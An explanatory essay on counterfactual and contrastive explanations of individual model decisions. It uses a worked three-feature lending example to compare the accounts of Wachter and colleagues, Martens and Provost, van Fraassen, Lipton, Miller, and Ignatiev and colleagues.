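# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of individual model decisions

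## Decisions, features and the form of a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision gives specific alternative values for certain inputs that would have changed the model's output. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by citing what made the difference between the two. The terms have separate histories, although some writers on machine learning treat them as near-synonyms. Philosophers developed the contrastive account to describe what people want to know when they ask why something happened. Computer scientists and lawyers took up the counterfactual form largely because it lets them explain one decision without describing the model.

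The usual example is a loan. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) begins with a bank's model rejecting a 28-year-old software engineer's mortgage application. She wants to know why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in the future. The second question is about recourse, which is a person's ability to obtain a better decision later by changing something within their power. A short sentence about her income might answer both questions or only one.

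### A small lending model

The input values that a model receives, such as income, are its features. A classifier is a model that uses the features to assign each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Most classifiers compute a score from the features and then compare it with a threshold, as Martens and Provost describe for web pages and news stories in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*.

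Take a lender whose model has three features: annual income I and debt D, both in thousands of pounds and neither below zero, and years in the present job, Y. The lender approves an application if

I − D + 2Y ≥ 40.

The left-hand side is the score and 40 is the threshold. Anna has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and four years in her job. Her score is 28, so the lender refuses her.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's output switches from one class to another. For this lender it is the flat surface on which I − D + 2Y equals 40, and Anna is 12 points short of it. An extra thousand pounds of income or a thousand pounds less debt adds one point, and an extra year in the job adds two. Any combination that adds up to 12 points would have changed the decision.

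| Change to Anna's inputs | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 − 10 + 8 = 28 | Refuse |
| Income 42 | 42 − 10 + 8 = 40 | Approve |
| Ten years in the job | 30 − 10 + 20 = 40 | Approve |
| Debt 0 | 30 − 0 + 8 = 38 | Refuse |
| Income 35 and debt 3 | 35 − 3 + 8 = 40 | Approve |

So an income of 42 would have been enough without any other change, and so would ten years in the job. Each is a valid counterfactual, meaning a changed input for which the model gives the other output. Clearing Anna's whole debt is not one, because it leaves her at 38. Debt cannot go below zero, so no change to her debt alone would have got her the loan.

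Clearing the debt closes ten of the twelve missing points, a large effect on the score, but it doesn't change the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are separate tasks, partly because a feature can greatly affect the prediction without changing the decision. Real lenders also take more steps to get from a prediction to a decision than Anna's lender does. A model may estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender may then combine that estimate with the interest rate and grant a risky loan because the rate is high. Anna's lender uses a single formula, which keeps the arithmetic short.

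In contrastive explanation, the fact is what happened, which in Anna's case is the refusal. The foil is the alternative that the questioner contrasts with the fact, here an approval. Tim Miller concluded in a survey of the social sciences, which Karimi and colleagues draw on, that people often leave the foil unspoken.

### The 2017 definition

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the counterfactual statement its now familiar form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The second sentence of their example is the counterfactual: "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000 ..."

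The general definition has the same two halves. In the first, the explainer states that the model returned score p "because variables V had values (v₁, v₂, …)". In the second, the explainer gives the same variables other values (v₁′, v₂′, …), adds the condition that "all other variables had remained constant", and states the score p′ that the model would then have returned. In Anna's case, the model returned 28 because her income was 30. If her income had been 42, with her debt still at 10 and her years in the job still at 4, it would have returned 40.

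An equally true statement of the same form cites her four years in the job and gives ten as the alternative. Both statements fit the definition. Wachter and colleagues accept that many such statements will usually be available, and describe the ideal one as the statement that changes the values as little as possible. They call the altered case the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of David Lewis, who analysed counterfactual statements by comparing how similar possible worlds are to the actual one. A computer needs a distance function to make this comparison, which is a formula for measuring how far a changed input is from the original. Wachter and colleagues also doubt that the closest case is always the most useful to the person asking, and suggest giving several varied counterfactuals where that would help more.

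The definition came out of the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if the belief is sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues changed one term in this condition, so that q explains why S believes p if S would not believe p were q false. They add that such a statement describes the believer and need not match reality. Their example is someone who finds a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The trust may well vanish if the birthday were in another month, but it doesn't follow that star signs affect honesty. The same holds when the believer is a lender's model. Anna's score would rise with more years in the job because the formula awards two points a year, whether or not long service makes anyone likelier to repay.

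This is also why nobody has to open the "black box" of the title. Checking a statement about Anna only requires running the model again with the other income and looking at the output. The advantage is small with a formula of three terms and grows quickly with the size of the model. One network that Wachter and colleagues trained on data about law students is tiny by current standards but still has 941 weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A student would learn nothing from a list of these weights. The counterfactual for one student, about the score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), fits in a line: "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

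Wachter and colleagues had the EU's data protection regulation in view, but they set out the purposes of an explanation from the standpoint of the person whom the decision affects. They name three aims:

- to understand why the decision-maker reached this decision;
- to have grounds for contesting it;
- to see what would have to change for a better result in the future, given the model now in use.

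A counterfactual explanation can serve some of these aims much better than others. Suppose the lender tells Anna that she would have got the loan if she had been in her job for ten years. If she has worked there for ten years but the lender's file lists four, she knows that the error decided her case, and she has something to contest. If the file is right, she learns something about why the lender refused her, but all she learns about the future is that six more years in the job would be enough.

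### Earlier versions of the idea

Much older systems gave reasons that were close to counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues cite a rule-based program that recommends a tax cut and, when the user asks why, answers that a tax cut requires high inflation and a trade deficit, and that both are present. They turn this into two counterfactuals: the program would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, or if there had been no deficit. The older method did not explain how inflation came to be classed as high, because the people who wrote the program had decided such things beforehand. A counterfactual, by contrast, can connect the raw inputs to the final output.

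The closest precursor in machine learning is a method for text. In *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2011) addressed why a classifier had put a particular document in a particular class. The working paper appeared in March 2011 and the journal article in 2014. Their practical case was advertising. Firms do not want their advertisements to appear on pornographic or hateful web pages, so classifiers screen the pages, and a publisher whose page is blocked may well demand a reason. A list of every word's weight is no use as an answer when the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words or more.

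Martens and Provost therefore defined an explanation as a set of words in the document such that removing all of them changes the document's class but removing only some of them does not. For one page that a classifier had labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Such sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and has them confirm their age, which would explain the less obvious word "welcome".

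Researchers disagree about how far the 2017 proposal went beyond this. Wachter and colleagues credit Martens and Provost with an interest, unique in machine learning at the time, in changing inputs to alter a classifier's response, but judge their method to be tied to documents and hard to extend to continuous quantities or even to adding words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, call that reading mistaken and describe Martens and Provost's 2014 article as, to their knowledge, the first counterfactual framework for explaining decisions. In their general version, an explanation is a set of features that is "causal", meaning that changing all of them to certain reference values changes the decision, and "irreducible", meaning that changing only some of them does not. Removing a word is the special case in which the reference value is zero.

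Applied literally, the removal method finds no explanation for Anna's refusal. Setting her debt to zero brings her score to 38, setting her income or her years to zero lowers it, and no combination of zeros reaches 40. But Martens and Provost had put aside the question of why a document failed to enter a class. They also said that their method was not meant for uses such as credit scoring, where regulators often require that every possible decision be justifiable in advance.

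The method works with other reference values. If the lender takes 45 as the reference income, perhaps because the average applicant earns that, income alone explains the refusal, because Anna would have scored 43. If the reference values are 35 for income and 3 for debt, neither change is enough alone (the scores are 33 and 35), but together they bring the score to exactly 40 and form an irreducible explanation. So the framework does extend to numbers, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues maintain, but the explanation depends on reference values that somebody has to supply. The researchers accept this and leave the choice to people who know the application. The 2017 method needs a distance function instead of reference values, because it searches for the new values itself.

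### Features that depend on one another

Both approaches change some features and hold the rest fixed. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the features as if they were independent. They defend it on the grounds that counterfactuals can help people check their data for errors, and an error in one entry does not necessarily mean there is an error in another. They add that an accurate account of how the features influence each other is very hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay reader.

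Such an account usually takes the form of a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that describe how each variable depends on its direct causes. Causal modelling goes back to the statistics of the 1920s, and *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* credits Judea Pearl with this version. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. All other variables are endogenous, and equations compute their values from exogenous variables, other endogenous variables, or both. Pearl's full definition also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, for cases where their exact values are unknown.

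The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and where the knob is set. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and whether meat is on the grill. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

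An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, and only the variables it affects change in response. Formally, one replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting the flame to 1 makes the meat rare, because the meat's equation still takes the flame as an input. The gas level stays at 3, because the flame does not affect it. Turning the knob to 1 would also have produced a flame of 1 and rare meat, but it would have lowered the gas level to 1 as well, so the choice of which variable to intervene on matters even when the final result is the same.

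Wachter and colleagues compare their procedure to Pearl's "mini-surgeries", which are interventions of this kind. Both set chosen variables to new values, but Wachter and colleagues' procedure needs no equations connecting one feature with another.

Anna's circumstances do include such a connection. She can raise her income only by changing employer, and a change of employer resets her years in the present job to zero. Let E be 1 if she changes employer and 0 if she stays, and let R be the rise that a new employer would pay her, in thousands of pounds. The structural equations are then

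I = 30 + R × E

Y = 4 × (1 − E).

Income (I) and years in the job (Y) are endogenous here, and E directly causes both. Her debt (D) is exogenous and equals 10. The lender's formula takes I, D and Y as inputs but doesn't include the equations that determine I and Y.

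## Stating the why-question

Anna asks the lender, "Why did you refuse me?" Her question leaves open what would count as an answer. She may want to know why she didn't get the full amount or why she got nothing at all, and she may want the lender's rule or something she can act on. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, takes the example from Alan Garfinkel, who pointed out that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. But the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a good life.

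Bas van Fraassen based a theory of explanation on this dependence of answers on questions. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, from his book *The Scientific Image* (1980), he defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Philosophers call such a theory erotetic, meaning "concerning questions".

### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with three things, Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩. The topic Pₖ is the statement the questioner wants a reason for. The contrast class X contains the topic, which is the fact, and the alternatives to it, which are the foils. An answer must bear the relevance relation R to the topic and the contrast class to count as the kind of reason requested.

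His example is a warped conductor in a power station. An engineer who asks why it warped may be comparing it with another conductor or with the shape it used to have. She may want the events that led up to the warping, or the standing conditions, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength, that allowed those events to warp the conductor. She may even want to know what function the warping serves. The same sentence can express any of these questions, and the context determines which.

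A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true exactly when the topic and A are true and the foils are all false, and it counts as an answer only if A bears relation R to the topic and the contrast class. For van Fraassen, "because" signals only that A is relevant to this question, and adds no claim about causes or about what would otherwise have happened. If someone asks why he got up at seven, he can cite the milkman's clatter if the question is about the events that led to it, but not if it is about his motives.

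A counterfactual explanation therefore answers a why-question whose relevance relation requires the answer, A, to cite input values that, if changed in some way, would have switched the output to the foil.

### Rejecting a question and grading its answers

Every why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that no foil is true, and that at least one true statement bears the relevance relation. Someone who denies one of these presuppositions is correcting the question, not answering it. If the lender approved Anna's loan but sent the wrong letter, the right reply to her question is that it did not refuse her.

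Whether a question arises depends on the background K, the theories and information that the parties accept. K must imply that the topic is true and the foils are false, and it must not imply that any presupposition of the question is false. A question can therefore arise even when nobody knows the answer. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, uses paresis to illustrate when a question should be rejected. Only a small share of people with untreated syphilis develop this disease. A doctor can cite syphilis to explain why John has paresis and his brothers do not. If someone asks why John has it rather than other people with untreated syphilis, the doctor should reject the question, because medical knowledge implies that it has no answer.

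When a question does arise, it may have several true answers. Van Fraassen compares them in three ways, though he says he has less confidence in this part of the theory:

- how probable A is, given the background;
- how strongly A favours the topic over the foils;
- how A compares with the other answers available, including whether one of them makes A irrelevant.

An answer favours the topic most strongly if, together with the background, it implies the topic and rules out every foil. Otherwise, it should raise the topic's probability relative to the foils, even if the topic becomes less probable overall. In van Fraassen's numerical example, the topic and nine foils each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 and each foil's to far below that.

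He illustrates irrelevance with a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women tend to apply to the departments with lower rates. "Janet is a woman" seems to help explain why the university rejected her. But once we know that she applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so her choice of department is the more telling answer.

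Favouring is hard to measure because the parties already know the topic is true. Van Fraassen therefore uses only a part of the background, K(Q), which must not imply the topic. Suppose that in Anna's case K(Q) contains the lender's formula, her debt of 10 and her four years in the job. Her score is then I − 2, where I is her income. This leaves the decision open until the lender adds that her income is 30, so income rates highest as an answer.

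Her debt can't receive them in the same way. With an income of 30 and four years in the job, her score is 38 − D, which is below 40 whatever her debt. Those facts already imply the refusal, so they can't all belong to K(Q), and the lender has to leave out her income or her years in the job before her debt can make a difference. Van Fraassen's grading agrees here with the counterfactual test, which her debt alone also fails. But he admits that he can say little about how to select K(Q), and leaves that to the context too.

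### Anna's question with different foils

Anna's lender has had only two outcomes so far, so the only foil was approval. Suppose it now has four. A score of 40 or more still earns the full loan. For scores from 34 to below 40, the lender offers a smaller loan, and for scores from 30 to below 34, it refers the application to a member of staff. It refuses anyone who scores below 30, including Anna, who scored 28. The table gives the smallest change in a single feature that would have produced each foil.

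| Why a refusal rather than... | Score needed | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| referral to a human | 30 | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| a smaller loan | 34 | 36 | 4 | 7 |
| the full loan | 40 | 42 | none is enough | 10 |

Anna's debt explains why she didn't get the smaller loan, but not why she didn't get the full one. A change can also be too large. An income of 42 is not a valid counterfactual when the foil is exactly the smaller loan, because it would have gotten her the full loan.

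Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, gives a rule for comparing the difficulty of such questions. Explaining P rather than Q is at least as easy as explaining P′ rather than Q′ if and only if P′ implies P and Q implies Q′. For a fixed topic, widening the foil therefore never makes the question easier. To explain why Anna got a refusal rather than anything else, the lender must cite something that rules out all three other outcomes, such as a score below 30. That also explains why she didn't get the full loan. A score below 40 would explain only this, because it doesn't rule out the other two outcomes.

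A wider foil makes a counterfactual easier to find. If the foil is "anything but a refusal", two more points are enough. A lender that doesn't state the foil could truthfully tell Anna that one more year in her job would have changed the outcome, even though it would only have got her a second look.

Gijsbers also requires the members of a contrast class to exclude one another, as these four outcomes do. "Why me and not my colleague?" doesn't meet this requirement, because the lender could have refused both applicants. He splits it into two questions, one for each applicant, and the same generalisation answers both.

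### Anna's question with different relevance relations

Anna may want different kinds of reasons even when the foil is still the full loan. If she accepts any input the model used, the lender can cite either her income or her years in the job.

Suppose the law forbids lenders to reward long service, because doing so penalises people who have taken time out to care for children. If Anna asks for a legally admissible reason, the lender cannot cite her years in the job, and income is the only single feature left to cite.

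She might instead ask about things she could have changed before applying, without leaving her employer. She can't raise her income in her present job or make the years pass faster, so she could only have changed her debt, and clearing it would not have been enough. Her question therefore has no true answer, and the lender should reject it and tell her that no change of that kind would have got her the full loan. If she asks the same question about the smaller loan, the answer is that her debt was 10 rather than 4.

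The three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for an explanation may therefore call for different relevance relations, even when people word the question the same way.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen tells a ghost story to argue that context can even reverse the direction of an explanation. A guest at a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace at teatime. The owner says he built the tower in 1930 to honour Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. Given the height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, the shadow has to be that long. A housemaid later tells the guest that the owner had murdered a maid he loved. The tower had to be that high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset.

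The story draws on an old puzzle about explanation. A tower of height h casts a shadow of length l = h/tan α when the sun is at angle α, so we can calculate either length from the other. Yet the height seems to explain the shadow, and not vice versa. In the housemaid's account, the shadow does explain the height, and van Fraassen takes this to show that the asymmetry depends on context.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, critics reply that the owner's desire for such a shadow explains the tower's height, not the shadow itself. That seems right, since the desire came before the tower and the causal order never changed. Cani defends van Fraassen but concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted the puzzle and did not solve it in its original form.

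The story does show how a question about purpose differs from one about mechanism. The formula and Anna's inputs explain her refusal. But if she asks why the lender awards two points a year, the answer may be that it wanted to turn away people who had recently changed jobs. The intended refusals would then explain the formula, and nobody could discover this by running the model again.

### The objection that anything explains anything

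In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected more generally that van Fraassen places no restriction on the relevance relation. Kitcher gives a short version of the argument in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. Take any two true statements, A and B. Let the topic be B, let the contrast class be B and not-B, and let R be a relation that holds only between A and this topic and contrast class. If the background implies B and doesn't rule out A, the question arises, and its only direct answer is "because A". So if A states the height of Ben Nevis and B states that Anna was refused, then on van Fraassen's account the height of Ben Nevis is the only explanation of Anna's refusal.

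Kitcher and Salmon also imagine someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, with "astral influence" as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then count as an answer. They think the right response today is to reject the question, and that van Fraassen has no way to do this.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, follow Alan Richardson in calling this a misreading. Van Fraassen wrote elsewhere in his book that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science limits the candidates, and the context then selects among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so van Fraassen can also reject the question about Kennedy. People also can't reject questions on a whim. In another of Lloyd and Anderson's examples, a man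 who denies that smoking has anything to do with lung cancer can't dismiss a question about smoking histories on the word of his tarot reader.

This reply deals with the examples of the stars and the mountain, but it relies on a restriction that the formal definition lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls the result "rather deflationary", because scientists sometimes disagree about whether a theory explains something even when they agree that it is true, and an appeal to accepted science won't settle that disagreement. The entry also gives the obvious rejoinder that perhaps no more ambitious theory is possible.

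Kitcher keeps van Fraassen's framework as an account of how everyday answers relate to ideal ones. He borrows Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, a complete explanation that ordinary answers give partial information about. Lloyd and Anderson object that scientists have no access to such a text beyond their current theories. For a lending model's output, however, the lender has the complete text, which consists of the formula and Anna's three inputs and does not include Ben Nevis. Once someone has fixed the foil and the kind of reason, arithmetic determines which answers are true, regardless of anyone's interests.

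### When the lender chooses the relation

The formula does not determine which kind of reason Anna should get. Van Fraassen's background K is what the parties to a conversation accept, but here only the lender knows the formula, and the lender writes the letter. Suppose Anna asks about any input the model used, but the lender gives only legally admissible reasons, telling her that her income was 30 and would have had to be 42. This answer is true and rates highest for favouring the refusal. But it leaves out that ten years in the job would have got her the loan, so Anna does not learn that the model rewards long service, which the law in this example forbids.

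The restriction that Lloyd and Anderson defend would not prevent this. It excludes astrology but allows both "any input the model used" and "any legally admissible reason" as relations. In van Fraassen's theory, the relation is part of the question, so the lender's fault is that it answered a question Anna didn't ask, as Sutton did with the priest. But the theory doesn't determine which question she is entitled to have answered. That has to come from law or ethics. Even a lender that keeps to Anna's own relation can choose whether to cite her income or her years in the job.

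## Finding the difference between what happened and the alternative

If Anna asks why the lender refused her rather than approved her, her income and her years in the job are equally good answers. She can narrow the question by naming someone who got the loan. Suppose the lender again has only two possible outcomes, and four other people have applied.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in the job | Score | Decision |
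|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 10 | 4 | 28 | Refuse |
| Ben | 42 | 10 | 4 | 40 | Approve |
| Carla | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 | Approve |
| Dev | 35 | 3 | 4 | 40 | Approve |
| Ella | 50 | 18 | 4 | 40 | Approve |

Income explains why the lender refused Anna rather than Ben, because they have the same debt and years in the job. Anna's years in the job explain why the lender refused her rather than Carla. Gijsbers would split each of these questions in two, one for each applicant. The philosopher Peter Lipton treats each as a single question, and most computer scientists in this field start from his account of what makes an answer correct.

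### Two accounts that Lipton rejects

The same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. Peter Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. According to Lipton, the peasant is asking why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why it struck India rather than other countries. In both questions the fact and the foil are compatible, since two years or two countries can both have a famine, even though the words "rather than" suggest that only one could have happened.

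On the exclusion model, which Lipton associates with Dennis Temple, we explain a contrast by explaining the fact and then pointing out that the fact ruled out the foil. This fails when the fact doesn't rule out the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones, yet we can explain the contrast by saying that only Smith had untreated syphilis. The model also fails for a race, where only one runner can win. If Johnson runs unusually well at high altitude, the altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also good at altitude. The exclusion model can't make this distinction, because it implies that anything that explains Johnson's win explains why he won rather than any of the losers.

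*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) describes Temple's position a little differently, as the view that "Why P rather than Q?" simply means "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replies that one would then have to explain both P and not-Q, which is more than the questioner wants. Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders by their legs, eyes, wings and stinger. Someone who knows only that the creature in a picture has four wings can't fully explain why the program labelled it a bee, but they can explain why it was labelled a bee rather than a fly, because a fly has two wings.

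David Lewis proposed in 1986 that the explainer should cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had the alternative occurred. He explained why he had gone to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him. His wish to be among friends would not explain the difference, because he had friends in Oxford too and the wish would equally have been a cause of his going there.

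Lewis's account gives the right answer for the race but makes compatible contrasts too easy to explain. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis can't explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis. Smith's syphilis still passes Lewis's test, because it would never have caused paresis in Jones. Anna's four years in the job also pass, because they kept her score down and would not have contributed to a refusal of Ben. On Lewis's account, they therefore explain why the lender refused her rather than him, even though he has four years as well.

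The account also fails if Oxford had invited Lewis too. Monash's invitation would then no longer explain his choice, but it would still count as an explanation under the account because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Considering invitations in general, instead of the particular one from Monash, does not fix the problem. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so Monash's invitation would not count as an explanation under the revised account even if it was the only one he received.

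### The difference condition

Lipton compares the two cases as they actually were, following John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic of the controlled experiment. If two cases share every possible cause but one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, we may infer that it is a cause. Someone explaining a contrast already knows the effect and the foil, and looks for the same kind of earlier difference between the two cases.

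Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, quote Lipton's 1990 difference condition. It requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite something that helped to cause P and has no counterpart, or "corresponding event", in the history of not-Q. Smith's syphilis qualifies if Jones had none, and the Monash invitation qualifies if Oxford sent none. In Anna's question about Ben, P is that Anna was refused and Q is that Ben was refused, so the history of not-Q is the history of Ben's approval. Her income of 30 has no counterpart in that history, but her four years in the job do, so the explanation cannot cite them.

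Lipton says the condition is too simple as it stands, and lists questions that a fuller account would have to answer. One is how to describe the cause. "An income of 30" has no counterpart in Ben's case, but "an income under 50" does, since he earns 42. Another is what makes one event correspond to another. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. Correspondence is easier to judge in a lending model than in most of life, because one applicant's income plainly corresponds to another's.

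Lipton also asks whether the absence of the corresponding event is enough, or whether the absent event must be one that would have helped cause the foil. He leaves open what to do when the cases differ in several ways. Dev has a higher income than Anna and a smaller debt, and neither difference would have been enough alone. Ella has a much higher income but also a larger debt. If lowering Anna's score is enough to make her debt of 10 a cause of her refusal, then that debt technically satisfies the condition, since Ella's debt is not 10. But giving Anna this explanation would be absurd, because Ella owes more.

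### Which absences explain

Another gap in the 1990 wording is that it only lets the explainer cite something present in the history of the fact and missing from the other history, whereas people often cite things that did not happen. In one of Lavelle and colleagues' examples, Daisy's houseplant died because she did not water it. But once absences are allowed, far too many of them qualify as explanations. Milk goes off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge, but the Queen did not put it back either, and the milk would have kept if the Queen had.

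Lewis accepted all such absences as causes and held that most are just not worth mentioning. On his view, it is true but odd to say that we are alive because there is no nerve gas in the air. Lavelle and colleagues prefer to exclude irrelevant absences, and they do so by swapping fact and foil. If the presence of something explains why P rather than Q, its absence explains why not-Q rather than P. In their example, two people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, and only the one who swims well dives in. The ability to swim well explains why that person dived in, so the lack of it explains why the other stayed ashore.

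They therefore restate the condition as requiring a difference between two histories that accounts for the difference between their outcomes, whichever history has the missing item. The foil then limits which absences count. When someone asks why Daisy's plant died, the assumed alternative is a plant that lives on in her care. The Queen waters it in neither history, so her not watering it is not a difference between them. Likewise, Anna's refusal depended as much on no stranger having granted her a pension of 12 as on her employer not paying her 12 more. If Ben's income is all salary, only her employer not paying her more separates her from him.

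Such a claim can still be wrong. Lavelle and colleagues test it with a method they call difference closure, in which one makes the fact's history like the foil's and checks whether the foil's outcome follows. Daisy's housekeeper might admit that he did not water the plant but deny that this killed it, because Daisy had overwatered it for months and it had a fatal rot.

The evidence for this is usually indirect with plants and people, but the lender can test it just by running its model again. Anna scores 40 with Ben's income, so that explanation passes. Neither Dev's income nor his debt passes the test alone, so the lender must cite both. Anna would score 20 with Ella's debt. For these applicants, at least, the test settles which differences to cite when there are several.

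### When there is no second applicant

Anna's original question was about her own approval, so there is no second history in which to look for a missing event. Lipton finds this kind of case the hardest to fit into his account. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but this explanation involves only one thermometer.

He suggests that the second case is a substitute. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself as he would have been without paresis, but nobody can observe that, so we use Jones. When we ask "Why Smith rather than Jones?", we are often asking how Smith's past would have differed if he had not had paresis.

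Philosophers call this a backward counterfactual because it concerns what would have been different earlier if a later event had changed. Backward counterfactuals are much vaguer than forward ones. A match would not have lit if nobody had struck it, but it is unclear whether somebody would have struck it if it had not lit. Lewis thought that, on the standard way of resolving the vagueness, the past would have been the same. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature would then have had to be different, which Lipton finds incredible. He adds that Lewis can't consistently hold this view. If Lewis had gone to Oxford partly to see friends, he would have written other letters and booked other tickets.

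Lipton holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. For the lender, this would mean that if it had approved Anna, it would have used the same formula on different inputs, as in the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues describe. On Lewis's reading, it would have used a different formula on the same inputs.

That still leaves many possible pasts. A specific foil narrows them down in two ways, which Lipton calls focussing and fixing. It focusses the question by replacing "if Johnson had lost" with "if Johnson had lost to Christie". It fixes whatever the two cases have in common, including things the questioner doesn't know about. When Anna names Ben, she fixes her debt and her years in the job, even if she doesn't know what his are, so only her income can vary.

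This is also why Lipton thinks a contrastive answer can be more useful than a complete one. A driver whose car is emitting black smoke might receive a full list of conditions that together guarantee the smoke. Many of these conditions also keep the engine running, so removing one would only stop the car. If the driver asks why the car is smoking rather than running normally, the answer is far more likely to identify the fault.

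When Anna's foil is her own approval, nothing determines which of the changes that would have got her the loan happened in the alternative. Lavelle and colleagues say that the explainer must construct the history of the outcome that did not occur, and that something has to determine where it branches off from the real one. They return to Clover, who always puts the milk back but was distracted that morning by a call about a job interview. Saying that the milk went off because she left it out is correct, but citing the call may be better, because that is where the two histories diverged.

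The difference condition can't be applied to a lone applicant without a rule for building the missing case. They mention minimal disturbance to the course of events but say no more about it. The distance function of Wachter and colleagues provides a rule that a computer can apply. It also settles the choice between income and years, as naming Ben or Carla would have.

### Formal definitions

Miller uses structural causal models to turn Lipton's condition into a definition, with a separate version for each of Anna's two kinds of question. Anna asks an "alternative" question when she wants to know why the fact occurred rather than a hypothetical foil in the same situation, such as her own approval. She asks a "congruent" question when she compares two actual situations, such as hers and Ben's. The comparison can also be between two models, for instance if an application was approved under last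 year's formula but is refused under this year's. The difference may then lie in the formula.

The answer to either question pairs values that helped cause the fact with different values of the same variables that cause, or would have caused, the contrasting outcome. For the bee and the fly, the pairs are a stinger against no stinger, and four wings against two. No value may appear on both sides, so the explanation leaves out the six legs, which helped to make the picture a bee but which flies also have. An explanation must also tell the questioner something they did not already know.

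For an alternative question, Miller requires only that the other values help to cause the foil in at least one hypothetical setting. Both "an income of 30 rather than 42" and "four years rather than ten" meet this requirement, so the definition can't be used to choose between them.

Dev's case raises a different difficulty. Miller counts a value as part of a cause only if it belongs to a minimal set of values that could have been changed to alter the outcome. Anna's income and her years in the job each form such a set. Her debt doesn't belong to one, because changing it alone could not have altered the outcome, and any larger set that includes it and would work also contains income or years, so it is not minimal. The contrast between Anna and Dev therefore includes only their incomes, 30 and 35, although an income of 35 would have left her at 33. Miller states a theorem that exchanging all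 the cited values produces the other outcome, but it doesn't hold for this pair. A looser variant of his definition, which drops minimality, includes the debt.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define a contrastive explanation without using a second case. It is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed, with the rest fixed, to alter the output. It lists the features but not the new values. They contrast it with an "abductive" explanation, which answers a plain "why" question with a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other values are.

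Anna's refusal has two contrastive sets, {income} and {years}. It has one abductive set, {income, years}, because those two values rule out approval whatever her debt is. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the two kinds of set always determine each other. Each abductive set is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets, which means that it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Each contrastive set is related to the abductive sets in the same way.

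The relation holds only when the foil is "any other output". Under the lender's earlier four-outcome scheme, the contrastive sets for the full loan are still {income} and {years}. But Anna's income and years no longer guarantee a refusal, because she could clear her debt, score 38 and get the smaller loan.

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for models trained on six public datasets. The contrastive explanations were generally smaller, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features, which makes them easier to read. They were also more numerous, with an average of about 67 per case for one dataset, so a lender may have to choose among many more answers than the two in Anna's case.

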